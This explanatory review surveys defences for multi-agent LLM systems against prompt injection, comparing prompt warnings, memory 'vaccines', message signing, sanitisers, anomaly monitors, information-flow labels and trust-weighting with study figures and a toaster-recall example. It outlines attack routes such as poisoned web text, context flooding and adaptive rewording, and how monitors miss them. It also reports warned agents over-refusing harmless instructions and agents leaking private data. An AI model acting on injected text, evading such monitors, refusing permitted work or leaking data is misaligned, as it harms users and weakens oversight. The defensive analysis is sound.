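The defence with the least overhead is to tell the agents to watch for attacks. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) gave every sub-agent of a coding assistant about 500 tokens of security guidelines. The failure rate fell from 19.5% to 2.6% against single-message attacks, and from 75% to 47% (from 24 to 15 of 32 cases) against attacks spread over a conversation.

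An attacker who could hold a conversation therefore still succeeded nearly half the time, though it took more turns and effort. Successful attacks tended to disguise a harmful request as part of the agent's normal job. Warnings are weak against this disguise because a coding assistant that refused to write or run code would be useless.

Warnings can also make agents refuse harmless requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, using five OpenAI models from 2024. An attacker sent one agent instructions meant to get the group to blow up the laboratory. The researchers tested warnings and "vaccines", which are false memories of safely handling a malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents only had to resist the attack, and an active version, in which they also had to stop it from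 spreading.

The researchers ran 180 simulations for each defence. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often the agents followed them.

| Defence | Laboratory survived | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
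| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The lost cooperation is the "security tax" of the title. It was largest for one version of GPT-4o. With the active warning, that model's laboratory survived every attack, but its agents followed only 16.7% of the harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. A developer who tested only the attacks would have seen a perfect result and missed this drop.

The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation as the warnings did, perhaps because an example shows a model more precisely what to refuse. They weren't clearly better at stopping attacks, since the laboratory survived 162 times with the active vaccine and 158 times with the active warning. The cooperation test measured only whether agents would follow odd instructions, not whether the group finished its research, so the effect on real work could be smaller or larger.

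### Four measures on one system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* started with a system that already had warnings in its prompts. Its six agents analysed financial documents, with an orchestrator directing agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers wrote 50 versions of each of 14 types of attack and counted a success when an agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and reported the highest success rate of the three. They then added four measures, first separately and then together:

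- *Message signing* attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, along with a record of the agents that contributed to it.
- *Sanitisation* checks every message for the wrong format, excessive length and text that reads like an instruction.
- *Scoped permissions* give each agent access only to the tools its role requires.
- *Anomaly detection* looks for messages that depart from the expected pattern of communication.

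The table shows attack success rates by attack route. The last column averages the 14 attack types, weighting each equally.

| Measure | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator | All 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
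| Scoped permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The paper reports an overall rate of 4.2% with all four measures, but its own figures average 3.2%. Either would be a large improvement. No single measure brought the average below 18%, because each left at least one route almost as open as before. This is the best argument for combining measures.

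The extra checks added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job that normally took 4.8 seconds, a slowdown of 4.7%. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate jobs the protected system completed, which would matter more to most companies than the delay.

The results also come from a single system doing one kind of work, with models that newer ones have replaced. Some of the measures' separate effects are hard to explain. One attack, which floods an agent with text to push its instructions out of its history, worked 28% of the time. The sanitiser's length limit is supposed to prevent this, yet sanitisation didn't lower the success rate of attacks through messages. The paper doesn't list flooding among the attacks that signing prevents. But if signing had left flooding at 28%, the average for the four attacks through messages would have been at least 7%, not the reported 2.8%. The table is therefore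 better evidence that the measures complement each other than of how much each one contributes.

### Filters and anomaly detectors

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still interrupt a lot of work when it checks every message. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If those errors were independent, about 30% of jobs with 15 harmless messages would have at least one flagged. The firm would then have to stop the job, ask a person to look at the message, or let the agent try again.

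Most flagged messages would be harmless, because attacks are rare. Suppose ten of every 10,000 messages are malicious and the filter catches eight of them. It would also flag about 230 harmless ones, so only about 3% of flagged messages would be malicious. People who review these messages may soon stop reading them carefully.

Anomaly detectors track which agents message each other, so they can work without understanding the text. For example, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes GUARDIAN, which represents agents' interactions as a graph that changes over time and flags patterns that look like collusion or escalation. This would help if the toaster firm's web agent suddenly wrote to the email agent directly. It would miss most of the theft in the recall example, because the messages follow the normal route from the web agent to the records agent to the email agent,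 and only the final recipient is unusual.

How well a detector works also depends on what information it has and when. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that a monitor covering the whole system may have only coarse logs, while one attached to a single agent has more detail but doesn't cover the rest of the system. They describe SAIGuard, which predicts how a message would change the agent receiving it and can block the message before delivery. An alarm raised after delivery may be too late, because the agent could already have saved the text in its memory.

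### Signed messages

The sender's software signs a message by combining the text with a secret key. Other agents can check the signature without knowing the key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Signing is therefore a good defence against impostors and against attackers who alter messages in transit, as in the Agent-in-the-Middle attack.

But a genuine sender may be passing on an attacker's words, as with the false error reports. The web agent would sign a summary that contained the stranger's comment, and the valid signature would give the records agent more reason to trust it.

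A record of where content came from could help by showing that part of a summary came from a public web page. Someone still has to decide what other agents may do with such content, and information-flow rules are a way to decide this in advance.

### The recall under an information-flow rule

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares ordinary access control to a gate, which allows or blocks an agent's use of a tool without considering where the agent's information came from. An email agent needs permission to send email, so an attacker who fools the agent can use that permission. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point and describes CaMeL, a system that also checks where the data came from before each use of a tool.

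Information-flow control attaches a label to data when it enters the system and passes the label on to everything the data may have influenced. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, model a strict version with two labels, low and high. Whenever an agent receives something, its label becomes

new label = the higher of the agent's old label and the label of what it received

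The label never goes back down. In the toaster firm example, a high label means that a stranger may have written part of the text, and the firm's software stops agents with a high label from sending email. All three agents start with low labels.

| Step | What happens | Agents with a high label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web agent reads the recall page | Web |
| 2 | It sends a summary to the records agent | Web, records |
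| 3 | The records agent finds the customers and sends the list to the email agent | All three |
| 4 | The email agent tries to send the list to the stranger, and the software blocks it | All three |
| 5 | The email agent tries to warn the customers, and the software blocks it | All three |
| 6 | The next day, the manager asks the email agent to confirm a delivery, and the software blocks it | All three |

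The software stops the theft in step 4 without having to recognise it, so the rule works however the stranger's comment is worded, even if it fools all three agents. But the email agent has the same label in step 5, so the firm also loses the recall warning, which was the purpose of the job. This would happen even if nobody had posted a comment.

In step 6, the rule blocks an email that has nothing to do with the recall, because the email agent's memory still contains text influenced by the page. Security researchers call this gradual spread "label creep". Clearing the agent's memory after each job would prevent it but would also erase anything useful the agent had learned.

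The rule is crude because software can't easily tell which part of an agent's history influenced a given sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of it did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing the all-or-nothing label with an estimate of how much information from each source the output contains. That would block less work, but the firm would have to decide how much of a stranger's influence to accept.

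### Getting the lost work back

The firm can recover the recall warning if it has a safe way to remove a label. The narrow form described earlier would work, because the software that checks its entries could pass them on with a low label.

Another defence keeps untrusted text away from the agents that need to act. In a pattern that *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) attributes to Willison, one model has tools but never sees untrusted data, while a second model reads the data but has no tools. The paper's own design lets the agent that reads the data use some tools, with labels limiting which ones. In *APPA* (2026), an agent creates a temporary copy of itself to read risky material. The copy picks up the label and returns an answer in a restricted format, and the original agent continues with its history unchanged.

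The firm could also have the manager approve blocked emails. This works well for one recall but badly for hundreds of small decisions, because people get tired and approve requests without reading them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that one operation in a five-agent system can produce five requests for approval, and that an attacker could send a dangerous one at a busy time. They recommend that software reject any request nobody answers in time, because some systems go ahead with the operation instead.

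How agents are linked affects how much work needs such rescuing. Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, without using language models, and measured the share of calls that involved a high label. For each task, they compared several topologies with an ideal one that had a direct link wherever one agent needed another's result. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share was higher than in the ideal topology by about five percentage points for stars, four for hierarchies and three for rings. A star does badly because its orchestrator picks up the label when it relays sensitive data, and can then pass the label to agents that never needed the data.

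Linking every pair of agents matched the ideal but gives the firm more links to monitor. Using more agents also reduced the share of calls with a high label, because each agent's separate history helped contain the spread. But in an all-to-all group, going from five agents to twenty increases the links from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the share without adding links. No arrangement came close to eliminating the problem, so developers would still need safe ways to remove labels. The simulation counts calls that a rule might block, not failed jobs, so it shows which designs lose more work but not how much a real company would lose.

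### Trust-weighting

Trust-weighting tries to identify unreliable agents and reduce their influence on the others, whereas information-flow rules treat all text from strangers as suspect. Abedini and colleagues compare trust-weighting with two alternatives that follow from their opinion model. Adding honest agents takes more computing, and making every agent more stubborn makes it harder for the group to agree. They prefer trust-weighting, which adjusts how much agents trust each other during the discussion, and they report that it protects the group while preserving cooperation.

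In the earlier example with four agents, a stubborn attacker persuaded three fairly open-minded agents that a false answer was 50% likely to be right. If they gave the attacker 10% of the weight instead of 25%, they would end up thinking it was about 29% likely.

Deciding which agents to distrust is the hard part. An attacker can build a good record before it misbehaves, and it can escape a bad one if it can rejoin under a new name. Scoring agents by how often they agree with the majority reduces the influence of correct minorities, which debating groups already tend to overrule. Yang and colleagues add that lowering an agent's influence does nothing about false claims the group has already saved or acted on.

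Trust between agents can also put private information at risk even when nobody is attacking. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), one agent asked another for help with ordinary tasks. In one task, the first agent needed the total of a team's salaries, and the second had each person's record. The researchers set the second agent's trust to low, default or high and counted how often it revealed more than the task required. As defences, they tested splitting the sensitive data among several agents and adding a guardian agent that could refuse or trim an answer.

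| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek, split data | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 3, no defence | 5% | 22% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3, split data | 15% | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama 3, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 23% |

Xu and colleagues found that the defences reduced average leakage by 13% to 30%. They emphasise a larger figure, a 38% to 88% fall in the variance of leakage between trust levels, but a system that always leaked would get a perfect score on that measure. Splitting the data increased leakage at low trust, which the researchers attribute to the extra messages it required.

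The link between trust and leakage is also partly built into the experiment, because a higher trust setting made the agent less strict and its answers more detailed. Xu and colleagues report the other half of the paradox too, that trust made agents more successful at their tasks. But the success rates they quote for Llama 3 are identical to its leakage rates, so the paper doesn't establish that benefit. They also say the defences added turns and delay, but they don't measure how much.

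*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes making an agent's permissions depend on how much the system trusts it. This would limit what a suspect agent could do as well as what it could persuade others to believe. It would also make misplaced trust more dangerous, because an attacker with a good record would gain permissions along with influence.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence usually looks better in a test than it will in use, because a real attacker can study it and change tactics. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, the researchers rewrote failed attacks until they got past the warnings in the agents' prompts, then tested the four new measures against a fixed set of attacks. Because the attacks had been adapted to the old system but not to the new one, the improvement looks larger than it would against an attacker who knew about the new measures.

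The paper acknowledges this and cites Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, which found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. That figure comes from other systems and kinds of test, so the 4.2% would not necessarily rise to 85%. But it suggests that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of protection.

If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success within 17 attempts, even without adapting. An attacker who can see which attempts get further can also use that to improve the next one.

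Attackers gain more by adapting to some defences than to others. An attacker can keep rewording a message to get past a warning or a filter, but no wording will give the web agent access to customer records if the software doesn't allow it. The attacker then has to misuse the permissions the agents have or find another route. Yang and colleagues conclude that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same result. For example, a filter on messages won't help if the stranger's text reaches the records agent in a shared file.

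Yang and colleagues distinguish containing an attack from recovering from it. After removing a compromised agent, a developer may still have to find copies of its instructions in memory, cancel logins it passed on, and check agents it created. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers covered attacks that build up over several sessions, such as planting false entries in memory. Chu sorted the papers by seven parts of an agent system and four timescales. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. Only 18 of the papers were mainly about defences, so some gaps were almost inevitable, and companies may use defences they haven't published.

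### What OWASP and NIST ask for

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws in websites, published a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out these risks:

1. Attackers change an agent's goal.
2. Agents misuse legitimate tools.
3. Agents exceed their authority through stolen or overly broad credentials.
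4. Attackers tamper with the tools and other components that agents rely on.
5. Agents run code that nobody intended.
6. Attackers poison an agent's memory or context.
7. Agents communicate insecurely with each other.
8. Failures cascade from one agent to others.
9. Agents' confident explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions.
10. Agents act against their owners' intentions.

The seventh and eighth risks concern connections between agents. For insecure communication, *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, lists encrypted connections in which both sides prove their identity, signed messages, protection against attackers resending old messages, and a verified way for agents to find each other. These are sensible precautions against impostors and tampering, but none of them would remove the stranger's comment from the web agent's summary.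 For cascading failures, SC Media reports that OWASP describes symptoms to watch for, including rapid spread and feedback between agents. The OWASP list is voluntary guidance for developers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop technical standards for agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In a concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST requests evidence rather than setting rules for companies. It mostly asks how agents differ from other software, what new problems they create for identity and authorisation, and which existing standards might need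 to change. Developers could comment on how they limit permissions, keep audit records and control prompt injection, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 existing security frameworks, including OWASP's wider guidance on agents, against their list of 193 threats. They used a three-point scale and considered an average of 2 the minimum acceptable. The weakest area was non-determinism, with an average of 1.23. An agent may respond differently to the same input, so passing a security test once doesn't show that it will pass again. Data leakage was the next weakest at 1.34, and five threats were not covered by any framework.

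Nguyen and colleagues ranked OWASP's guidance first overall, with "65.3% coverage". But they also say that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, which would be impossible if OWASP's guidance covered 65.3% of all threats. The figure may be an average score of 1.96 out of 3, just below their threshold. If the lowest score on the scale is 1, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

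A low score doesn't always mean a serious weakness, because a framework could lose points for leaving out an attack that nobody has demonstrated. The toaster firm would learn more by checking whether a framework covers the routes an attack could take through its own office, starting with the one from the web page to the customer list.
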